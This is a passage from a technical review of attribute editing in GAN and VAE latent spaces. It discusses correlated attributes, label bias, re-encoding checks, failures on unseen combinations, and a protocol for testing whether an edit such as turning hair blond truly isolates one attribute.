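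The measurements for PGGAN fit this account. Gender, age and eyeglasses were strongly correlated in the real photographs and similarly correlated in the generated faces, and the angles between their directions were correspondingly small. Making a face older also tended to make it male.

Shen and colleagues corrected such edits by projection, which removes from one direction its component along another:

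n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂.

Let n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6n₂ = (0.36, 0.48) from n₁ gives (0.64, −0.48). This vector is perpendicular to n₂, since 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, so moving along it leaves the second attribute's score unchanged.

The correction weakens the edit. Adding n₁ raises the first score by 1 unit, but adding the projected vector raises it by only 0.64. If the dot product of the two directions were 0.9, the increase would be only 0.19, and if the directions were identical, it would be zero.

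In the published examples, projection made faces older without making them male, and added eyeglasses without changing age or gender. In one of these pictures, however, the hair blended into the background. Projection can only preserve attributes whose directions someone has found, and nobody had found one for the background.

The second direction also has to be accurate. In the example with group averages, suppose that half of all the faces are smiling. Then 59% of the women and 39% of the men smile, so the gender vector is (0.20, 1), which includes some change in smile. Subtracting from the smile vector (1, 0.20) its projection on this gender vector gives about (0.92, −0.19). The unwanted change in gender is almost as large as before, but in the opposite direction. Subtracting the projection on the true gender axis, (0, 1), would have given the correct answer, (1, 0).

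StyleGAN first converts the random code into an intermediate code, which need not follow a normal distribution. Nearly all the directions that Shen and colleagues found in the space of intermediate codes were already perpendicular, so projection changed almost nothing. Yet making a face older could still add eyeglasses. Perpendicular directions therefore don't guarantee separate effects when the attributes are not simple weighted sums of the code.

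### VAEs trained on correlated factors

Correlations can also affect the axes that a VAE learns without labels. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) explain why in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. Suppose large objects nearly always appear at large viewing angles. A VAE with an independent prior and one axis for each factor would also generate large objects at small angles, which the data hardly contain. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a model with an independent prior can exactly match data with correlated factors only if its code is entangled.

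Their proof also shows that if a disentangled model gives each factor its own independent axis, the average log probability of the images falls short of the best possible value by at least the mutual information between the factors. For two normal factors with a correlation of 0.8, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²), or 0.74 bits per image. White's counts give 0.20 bits for smiling and an open mouth, but only 0.01 bits for smiling and gender. The incentive to merge smile and gender is therefore very weak, and the model's other biases could easily outweigh it.

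To see what happens in practice, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models. Of these, 2,880 learned without supervision, using the six VAE methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared. The researchers made one pair of factors correlated and left the others independent. For two factors c₁ and c₂ scaled to the same range, they sampled images with a probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²),

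so a small σ means that the two values are nearly always close. They then calculated an entanglement score for each pair of factors, which is high if the same axes are important for predicting both. The table gives averages over 180 models per setting.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
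| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and small on the other two data sets, where even uncorrelated factors were harder to separate. When the correlation was weak, the models still mostly separated the factors. Scores that cover all the factors did not reliably reveal the problem, because a single entangled pair has little influence on the total.

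In the Shapes3D models trained on strongly correlated data, one axis typically made objects larger while turning the view, following the correlation. Another axis changed the two factors in the opposite combination. So the code still contained both size and angle, much like the earlier code (s + p, s − p). One such model could rebuild objects whose combination of size and angle had essentially no chance of appearing in training, although none of its axes changed size or angle alone.

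A few labels were enough to remove much of the entanglement. Träuble and colleagues found the two entangled axes, fitted a linear regression that predicted size and angle from them, and replaced the axes with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell to 0.15, still about twice the score of the other pairs. At σ = 0.4, it fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with 100 labelled images. The linear correction failed in some cases, such as when more than two axes were entangled or when a factor had no natural order, like object colour.

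Training on pairs of images that differ in only one factor worked even better and often gave a perfect DCI disentanglement score, despite the correlation.

### Joint changes in recent models

Newer face models still change some attributes together. In PCA-VAE, a 2026 autoencoder whose perpendicular axes are ordered by variance, Lu and colleagues found that the eighth axis runs from a sad, masculine face to a smiling, feminine one. On the tenth axis, sunglasses tend to appear with masculine features. The third axis also changes the face from masculine to feminine, so at least three axes involve gender.

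Lu and colleagues think these combinations probably reflect what occurs together in the photographs and are not artifacts of the model. They do not report testing this, and PCA can also mix two independent attributes if they account for equal variance. Training the same model on data with a balanced share of smiling men and women would help distinguish the two explanations.

The problem also affects edits to a model's weights. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that change what a large model produces. Each adapter in the study makes an image model draw one particular synthetic person. The researchers trained an autoencoder on several thousand adapters, so each latent code describes a set of weights instead of an image. They then used CelebA-style labels to find attribute directions in this space. Moving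 along the "male" direction changed hair length, jawline and facial hair together.

Balancing could help with the facial hair, which has labels, but CelebA has no label for hair length or jaw shape. The fitted directions are also partly arbitrary, because each code has 79,872 coordinates but only about 5,734 adapters were available for training. Grävinghoff and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't determine a unique direction. Many directions match the labels equally well, and they could have different side effects.

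Facial expressions pose a similar problem on a smaller scale, because some muscles usually move together. Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, edited single muscle movements in the latent code of a diffusion autoencoder. A simple direction for raising the inner eyebrows often raised the outer eyebrows too. They tried two remedies:

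- **Conditioning** gives the model that estimates the inner-brow movement the label for the outer-brow movement as well. The direction for the inner brow then no longer has to account for the outer one.
- **Projection** removes the component along an unwanted direction, as in InterFaceGAN. It is useful when images lack labels for the unwanted attribute, but it can weaken the edit if the two attributes really overlap.

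Conditioning requires some knowledge of cause and effect. For example, raised eyebrows can make a face look surprised. Comparing only faces that look equally surprised could therefore create a false link between facial movements, because a surprised face without raised eyebrows probably has another sign of surprise, such as an open mouth.

Both remedies made edited faces slightly more similar to real photographs of the same person making the intended expression. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the average rose from 0.813 to 0.823 with conditioning and to 0.830 with projection added. Kirchner and colleagues report that the average strength of the correlation between movements was 0.16 in real images and 0.09 in generated ones. This comparison is hard to interpret because each generated face was supposed to show exactly one of 12 movements. Even perfect edits would give a correlation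 of −1/11 between any two movements, or 0.09 in absolute terms. A small unwanted positive link between movements could bring the figure closer to zero and make imperfect edits look better than perfect ones.

### Errors and judgements in the labels

Faulty labels can create a link between attributes that are unrelated in the faces themselves. Errors that depend on another attribute do more damage to an attribute vector than purely random errors, which are fairly harmless. If half of the faces in the two-axis example smile and 14% of the smile labels are wrong at random, the vector shrinks from (1, 0.20) to (0.72, 0.144) but keeps its direction.

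White found that subtracting the vector for CelebA's "blurry" label made pictures sharper but also brighter, apparently because annotators were more likely to call a dark photograph blurry. Suppose half of the photographs are dark, 5% of both the dark and the light ones are really blurry, and annotators wrongly label another 5% of the dark ones as blurry. Dark photographs then make up 67% of those labelled blurry, but only 49% of the rest. A small labelling bias can therefore have a large effect on the vector for a rare attribute.

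Balancing was impossible because CelebA has no brightness label. White instead blurred a large set of photographs with a standard filter, encoded both versions and subtracted one average code from the other. The two groups contained the same photographs, so they differed only in the blur, and the new vector sharpened faces without brightening them. This is cleaner than balancing, but it works only for changes that a program can make to a photograph, so it can't produce a vector for age.

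Other labels have no clear correct answer. In the adapter study, the direction for "oval face" had barely any visible effect, which is consistent with the audit, where two annotators agreed on that attribute about as often as they would by chance. Grävinghoff and colleagues point out that several CelebA attributes are annotators' cultural judgements, and that a direction turns such a judgement into a continuous adjustment to a person's face.

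The "attractive" attribute is the clearest example. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) compares 13 attribute vectors and reports that the "attractive" vector correlates positively with makeup and negatively with male and grey hair. The paper takes this as consistent with women generally being considered more attractive, but the vectors only reflect how the annotators used the word for this set of celebrities.

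Many studies of generated faces get their labels from classifiers trained on CelebA, as InterFaceGAN did, so they can inherit these problems. *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs* (2021) warns that data balanced with an inaccurate attribute detector will still contain bias.

### A defect of the code or a correct report of the data?

Researchers disagree about how to view edits that change several attributes at once. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) move four faces along a beard direction. Three of the faces also change gender, which Esser and colleagues attribute to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data. On this view, the edit accurately reflects the photographs. Shen and colleagues similarly take the match between correlations in real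 and generated images as a sign that GANs learn how attributes are distributed.

Others treat a joint change as a defect. Träuble and colleagues accept that a model of the training data should reproduce its correlations, but argue that a useful code should keep the factors separate. For example, foot length and body height are correlated, but people can easily imagine one changing without the other. A code that separates correlated factors should also work better on a population with a different correlation, and it makes a protected attribute such as sex easier to keep out of a decision.

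The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the two-axis example, the answer to "How do smiling people in this collection differ from the others?" is (1, 0.20), and the answer to "What would this person look like with a smile?" is (1, 0). Face editing normally requires the second answer, while someone checking whether a model has learned its training distribution may want the first.

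An edited picture alone can't show why two attributes changed together. Suppose model A has the disentangled code of the example, and someone adds the unbalanced smile vector (1, 0.20). In model B, the decoder draws gender as axis 2 plus 0.2 times axis 1, and someone raises axis 1 alone by 1. Both edits add a full smile and shift gender by 0.20, so the pictures can be identical. Gender shifts in model A because of how the vector was computed, and in model B because axis 1 is entangled. Biased labels could also produce the same picture.

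If the joint change disappears after balancing the groups, the vector probably caused it. Another test is to change the training data and train a new model. In *Using latent space regression to analyze and leverage compositionality in GANs*, generated men smiled less often than generated women, as in the training photographs. After mouth swaps made the smiling rates more equal, a new GAN trained on the altered images showed a smaller imbalance. This is good evidence that the generator's proportions come from its data, though it doesn't test what an individual edit changes.

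The size of a joint change can also help show whether co-occurrence in the data explains it. In *EigenGAN*, He, Kan and Shan (2021) trained a GAN on CelebA without labels and found an axis that they named "gender". It carried 57% of the information in the gender label, but also 14% of the information about eyeglasses and 12% about smiling. By White's counts, a person's gender provides only about 1% of the information about whether they are smiling. If the axis affected smiles only because women smile more often than men in CelebA, it could carry no more than that 1%.

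The correlation between smiling and gender is therefore too weak to explain the 12%. Part of the excess may come from the measurement. It gave equal weight to all values up to 4.5 standard deviations from the centre, although faces can become exaggerated that far out, and it relied on a classifier to judge the faces. He et al. list entanglement among the limitations of their method, but note that a person can still identify which attributes an axis combines.

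Whether a joint change is an error depends on what the edited pictures should look like, even when the change is fully explained. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) specifies this for a CelebA test limited to people with blond or brown hair. In its sample, 30% of people are blond (7% of the men and 49% of the women), and the target is 30% for both men and women. By this standard, a method that turns blond women into mostly brown-haired men makes an error, although its output would match the proportions in the sample.

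## Does a clean edit show how the model represents an attribute?

Suppose a researcher raises axis 7 of a face code, and the hair turns from brown to blond while the rest of the picture stays the same. This shows how the decoder responds to axis 7 for a few starting faces. The claim that the model represents hair colour on axis 7 is broader. It implies that the encoder records hair colour on that axis, that no other axis carries it, and that the axis would work equally well on unfamiliar faces. On the strongest reading, it also implies that we know how the decoder turns the number into blond hair.

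### Re-encoding the edited picture

The encoder has finished its work before an edit begins, so the edited picture can't show how the encoder would read it. A re-encoding check can:

1. Decode the original code z, encode the resulting picture, and call the new code h(z).
2. Change one axis of z to get the edited code z′, then decode and encode in the same way to get h(z′).
3. Compare the change from h(z) to h(z′) with the change from z to z′.

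If the encoder and decoder agree, the change made to the code matches the change found by encoding the pictures before and after the edit. Suppose instead that the encoder records hair brightness on both axis 7 and axis 12, but the decoder uses only axis 7. A brown-haired person has the value −1 on both axes. Raising axis 7 to 1 gives a perfect blond edit but leaves axis 12 at −1. Encoding the edited picture gives 1 on both axes, which shows that the encoder also records hair brightness on axis 12.

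Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, turned this check into a measurement. They draw a code z from the prior and replace its value on axis j with another random value to get z′. For every pair of axes j and k, they then calculate

Mⱼₖ = √(½ × average of [hₖ(z′) − hₖ(z)]²),

where hₖ is the value on axis k after decoding and encoding. Two independent values from a standard normal distribution have an average squared difference of 2. The factor ½ therefore makes Mⱼⱼ equal to 1 when the encoder recovers every value on axis j exactly. Mⱼⱼ is 0 when a change on axis j leaves no trace that the encoder can detect. In the hair example, changing axis 7 gives a response of 1 on both axes, and changing axis 12 gives 0 on both.

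Leeb and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a β-VAE with 24 axes trained on Shapes3D. Changing axis 20 clearly affected the encoder's reading of axis 4, but changing axis 4 had no such effect on axis 20. The importance table behind the DCI score linked axis 4 to the object's size because the two were correlated in the encoded images, but the interventions showed that axis 20 was the main control for size. Someone using the DCI table to choose a size slider could have chosen the wrong axis.

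Leeb and colleagues describe axis 20 as a cause of axis 4. Changing axis 20 changes the object's size in the picture, and the encoder then maps part of that change to axis 4. Axis 20 can't literally cause axis 4 inside the decoder, because the decoder receives all 24 values at once.

They also computed a causal disentanglement score from a version of their measurements that uses factor labels. It was higher than DCI disentanglement for all eight models they compared, and they suggest that misleading correlations had lowered DCI. But the two scores also use different formulas, which could contribute to the gap. If 80% of an axis's effect falls on one of six factors and 4% on each of the others, their formula gives 0.76 and DCI's gives 0.54.

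A re-encoding check can fail because of the encoder rather than the axis. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary VAEs do not reliably encode their own generated pictures back to the codes that produced them. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured handwritten digit, the image drifted. The encoder learns only from the training images, and the VAE objective doesn't control how it responds to other images. To fix this, they added a term to the objective that keeps the code of a generated picture close to the code that produced it. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) proves that an optimal encoder inverts the decoder in the idealized limit where the decoder's assumed pixel noise approaches zero, though training may not find that encoder.

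The check compares h(z′) with h(z) rather than with z′ so that, if decoding and encoding shift every code by the same amount, the shift cancels out.

Good reconstructions don't show whether the encoder's and decoder's sides classify latent codes the same way, so that has to be checked separately. Hayashi (2026), in *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree*, studied systems that sort latent codes into discrete symbols using one rule for the encoder's side and another for the decoder's. The proof places codes on a grid, where the row gives the symbol under one rule and the column gives the symbol under the other. If three images lie in cells (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), the rules always agree, but if they lie in (1,2), (2,3) and (3,1), the rules never agree. In both cases, reconstruction is perfect and every symbol is equally common.

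That is a worst case, because the rules in the proof can be chosen freely. Hayashi's measurements on a VAE for handwritten digits are more relevant to editing. The two rules agreed on 77.0% of the codes of real digits but on only 52.5% of codes drawn from the prior. Since an edit can move a code away from those of real images, the check has to be run on the edited codes.

### Disentangled codes that give poor control

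In the opposite mismatch, the encoder produces an orderly code that the decoder can't use well. *Is Disentanglement enough?* (Pati and Lerch, 2021) demonstrated this with two-bar melodies. Nine factors determine each melody: the home note, the octave, the scale, the rhythm of each bar, and whether the notes of each of four chords run up or down. A program can read these factors directly from the notes, so judging the output doesn't require a trained classifier.

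Pati and Lerch used labels to train three kinds of VAE (I-VAE, S2-VAE and AR-VAE) to give each factor its own axis. The three models had similar MIG, SAP and modularity scores, and all rebuilt melodies with over 90% accuracy. The researchers then decoded six values along each factor's axis for each of 1,024 test melodies and counted how often each factor changed. I-VAE and S2-VAE caused clearly fewer unwanted changes than AR-VAE. The scale was the hardest factor to keep constant.

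In all three models, the encoder arranged the test melodies neatly by factor. But when Pati and Lerch decoded a grid of codes, I-VAE produced only 5 of the 28 possible rhythms along one rhythm axis, and in a different order from the encoder's. In AR-VAE, the scale did not change along the scale axis.

Pati and Lerch also decoded 10,000 codes from each model and checked whether the resulting melodies had valid factor values. On average, 54% of the melodies from S2-VAE did, compared with 45% for I-VAE and 24% for AR-VAE. An invalid melody might, for example, follow none of the three scales in the data. Pati and Lerch call the regions of latent space that produce invalid melodies "holes". Face models can have holes too, but they may be harder to notice because no simple program can decide whether a slightly odd face is valid.

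In *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation* (2026), Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues examined three models of recorded music with two codes each, one meant for timbre (the sound of the instrument) and one for structure, such as pitch and rhythm. They trained simple classifiers on one code and then on both. In the model SS-VQ-VAE, a classifier using only the structure code recognized chord types with 46% accuracy, and adding the timbre code changed this by 31 percentage points. The timbre code therefore contained a lot of information about chords, so replacing it to change the instrument could also alter the chords.

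Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues call disentangled codes necessary but not sufficient for control. "Necessary" is too strong for edits along a direction, which can also work with an entangled code.

### What the code left out

An edit can reveal only information that the code contains. Suppose that hair covers 1,000 pixels of a portrait and an earring covers 10, and that both change their pixels equally strongly. Recording the hair colour then reduces the squared error 100 times as much as recording the earring. If both add about the same amount to the KL penalty, a VAE may keep the hair colour and drop the earring. The hair edit looks equally clean whether or not the code records the earring, and a viewer who never sees the original photograph won't notice that the earring is missing.

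A decoder can also learn about images without using the code. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) points out that VAEs do not always autoencode. Researchers who applied them to sequences found that the models generally ignored the code unless the decoder was weak. A strong sequence decoder predicts each element from the previous ones, so it can learn many regularities without the code. If an image decoder learned to draw realistic strands of hair in this way, no change to the code would reveal that knowledge.

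Information can also be encoded on axes that nobody tried. In Leeb and colleagues' 24-axis model, two axes controlled the floor's hue. Plotted against both axes, the encoded images formed ten clusters, one for each hue. A viewer who saw a traversal of only one axis could easily mistake it for the model's complete representation of floor hue.

One way to find attributes lost in reconstruction is to compare original photographs with their unedited reconstructions. To look for other axes that carry hair colour, one can train a classifier to predict it from every axis except axis 7. Even if the classifier succeeds, it could be relying on a correlated attribute such as skin tone.

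### Combinations missing from the training data

A model may edit familiar kinds of images well but fail on new combinations of familiar attributes. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this by removing some combinations from the training data. For example, they removed all dSprites images with a square on the right but kept those with squares on the left or other shapes on the right.

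In the task used to obtain highly disentangled codes, the models received two images and an instruction that named one factor. They had to draw the first image with that factor taken from the second, and also rebuild both originals. The table shows results for Wasserstein autoencoders, which match the distribution of codes to the prior over the whole data set rather than for each image. For each condition, it shows the version with the higher DCI disentanglement score.

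| Combinations removed | DCI | Error on training images | Error on removed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: squares on the right | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| Shapes3D: pill shapes in half of the hues | 1.00 | 5.9 | 214.4 |
| MPI3D: cylinders in half of the arm's positions | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Shapes3D: certain pairs of floor and wall hues | 0.97 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| MPI3D: cylinders and spheres with a salmon background | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

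High disentanglement scores did not guarantee success on new combinations. When the models failed, they usually got the position or colour right but drew the wrong shape, such as an ellipse instead of a square.

Montero and colleagues attribute the difference to how the factors combine in the image. Floor and wall hue affect separate pixels, so a model can learn them independently. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the model must learn how they interact.

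This explanation fits the table but is incomplete. Montero and colleagues also used images of a circle that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. When they left circles in the centre out of training, the error on those images was 158, against 116 on the training images. When they left out circles in one corner, the error was 4,313, against 114. Horizontal and vertical position jointly determine the pixels in both cases, so whether the missing combinations lie between familiar ones also seems to matter.

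The encoder gave images removed from the training data the wrong codes, often close to those of images it was trained on. To rule out the decoder as the cause, Montero and colleagues trained a model on all of dSprites, froze its decoder, and trained a new encoder on data without squares on the right. The new encoder still failed on most of those squares. Encoders trained with labels to predict the factors, without a decoder, made similar errors.

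These experiments show that the encoder fails, but they don't show what happens in an edit. If someone moves a square from left to right by changing the position axis, the encoder receives only the familiar image, and the decoder has to draw the new combination. The frozen decoder was trained on every combination, so the experiments can't show whether a decoder could draw one missing from its training data. One could test this by making the edit and comparing the result with the true picture. A successful edit might still fail the re-encoding check, because the encoder gets the new combination wrong.

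Montero and colleagues tried several fixes. Showing the model all shapes equally often did not solve the problem. CascadeVAE, which uses discrete variables for categories such as shape, still replaced some of the missing squares with hearts, although its code was also less disentangled. LieGroupVAE, which represents factors as transformations, handled new pairs of floor and wall hues but not new colours for the pill shape.

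Many facial attributes affect the same pixels. For example, hair colour and hairstyle together determine how the hair looks, so an edit that turns hair blond could work on common hairstyles but fail on a style that appears only with black hair in the training data.

### From the code to the pixels

Even an edit that worked perfectly on every face would leave the decoder's computation unexplained. Suppose the brightness of a pixel is the product of m, which measures how much of the pixel is hair, and c, the brightness of the hair. One decoder could multiply the two numbers directly. Another could calculate

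[(m + c)² − (m − c)²] / 4,

which equals mc for all values. Both decoders produce the same picture from every code, so no edit can distinguish them. Someone would have to examine their internal activity, where only the second decoder has units for m + c and m − c.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, combined interventions inside and outside the network:

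- They changed one factor in the input image and recorded which axes and neurons responded.
- They changed one axis of the code and measured the effect on the picture.
- They replaced a neuron's activity with its activity for another image, a technique called activation patching.
- They estimated how much of the effect of an input change passes through a given part of the network, which they call mediation.

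Roy and colleagues trained six types of model: the ordinary VAE, β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-II and VQ-VAE, which has a discrete code. They trained each type with three seeds on each of five datasets, dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D, CelebA and SmallNORB (grey photographs of toys), for 90 runs in total. Their main measure, causal effect strength, is the average squared pixel difference caused by changing an axis.

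| Data set | Effect strength: VAE | β-VAE | DCI: VAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8.2 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Shapes3D | 22.8 | 18.8 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CelebA | 15.9 | 14.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| SmallNORB | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Roy and colleagues' analysis supports a trade-off between effect strength and DCI on only two of the data sets they tested, although they conclude that it holds on all of them. Across the models with continuous codes, the correlation was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on Shapes3D, but it was positive and far from significant on CelebA and SmallNORB. On MPI3D, the DCI calculation failed because some axes were unused.

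Even the dSprites correlation depends heavily on the β-VAE. Without it, the correlation between the published averages is only −0.42. The β-TCVAE in the comparison also nearly duplicates the ordinary VAE, because Roy and colleagues gave all three parts of its penalty a weight of 1, which makes the two models' objectives the same.

A separate test on dSprites varied only β. As β rose from 1 to 16, effect strength fell steadily from 8.1 to 3.1, while DCI rose unevenly from 0.09 to 0.57. This is better evidence for a trade-off within β-VAEs, although the test used one seed. The result is unsurprising, since a stronger penalty leaves less information in the code for changing the picture.

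Effect strength doesn't show what changed. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that moving a large object and slightly changing the colour of the whole image can give similar values.

For discrete codes, the measured effect strength can be close to zero even when the code matters. VQ-VAE replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors, called a codebook. If neighbouring entries lie at 0 and 1, moving a value from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the output, because both values are closest to 0. On dSprites, VQ-VAE's average effect strength was 0.17, even though it had the lowest reconstruction loss. Roy and colleagues describe its effect strength as nearly zero on every data set, but it was 9.4 on Shapes3D.

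An edit can also swap one codebook entry for another instead of moving the code in small continuous steps. Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026) use swaps of this general kind in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*. Their model builds its code as a sum of components, each based on a codebook entry, and they swap components to see which factor changes. Swaps suit a discrete code better, but they still test the decoder.

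Mediation analysis and activation patching use the network's internal activity, so they could in principle reveal more about the mechanism. For shape in a β-VAE trained on dSprites, the mediation strengths in the encoder's three convolutional layers were 0.139, 0.120 and 0.001. Roy and colleagues infer that the first two layers matter most. But the layers run in sequence, so replacing all the activity in the third layer would carry over the entire effect. The value of 0.001 presumably describes only parts of that layer, so it doesn't show that the layer is unimportant. The values were also nearly the same for size, orientation and position, so they can't explain how the encoder separates these factors.

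Roy and colleagues also measure circuit modularity, which is high when different factors affect different neurons. On Shapes3D, it reached 0.80 in the latent code of DIP-VAE-II but was close to zero in most convolutional layers, including those of the decoder. This suggests that the factors largely share neurons in the decoder, where an edit takes effect. It doesn't explain how those neurons turn a value on a hue axis into coloured pixels. Activation patching could help answer that, but Roy and colleagues give no summary measure for it.

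An explanation of the mechanism would have to be more specific. Researchers might propose, for example, that one group of decoder neurons marks the hair region and another supplies its colour. They could test this by disabling each group and checking whether new faces change as predicted.

### A protocol for testing an edit

The steps below apply to the edit that turns brown hair blond. They compare codes and pictures, so they can't reveal the decoder's computation, but they test the other parts of the inference.

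1. Choose the starting images, the axis and the size of the change in advance. One could draw 200 brown-haired faces at random from photographs that the model has not seen, and report the results for all of them. This tests whether the edit works beyond a few favourable examples. At a success rate of 90%, the standard error would be about two percentage points.

2. Measure hair colour with an independent classifier, one that played no part in training the model or finding the axis. Apply it to the original photographs, the unedited reconstructions and the edited pictures. Differences between the originals and the unedited reconstructions show what the code failed to retain.

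3. List the attributes that must not change, such as age, gender, smile, skin tone and lighting, and measure them before and after the edit. This tests whether the axis controls hair colour alone, as far as the list goes. If an attribute changes that often occurs together with blond hair, balanced data can help to explain why.

4. Encode the edited pictures and the unedited reconstructions again. The difference between their codes should match the edit on axis 7 and be close to zero elsewhere. This tests whether the encoder and decoder use the axis in the same way, and it may reveal other axes that carry hair colour.

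5. Train another model without one combination, such as blond hair with bangs, and try to produce that combination by editing. Comparing it with a model trained on all the photographs shows whether the edit extends to unseen combinations. Hair colour and bangs affect the same pixels, which makes this a harder test than blond hair with eyeglasses.

6. Repeat the procedure with at least five training seeds, choose the axis by the same rule each time, and report every run. This tests whether the method regularly produces a hair-colour axis or did so once by chance.
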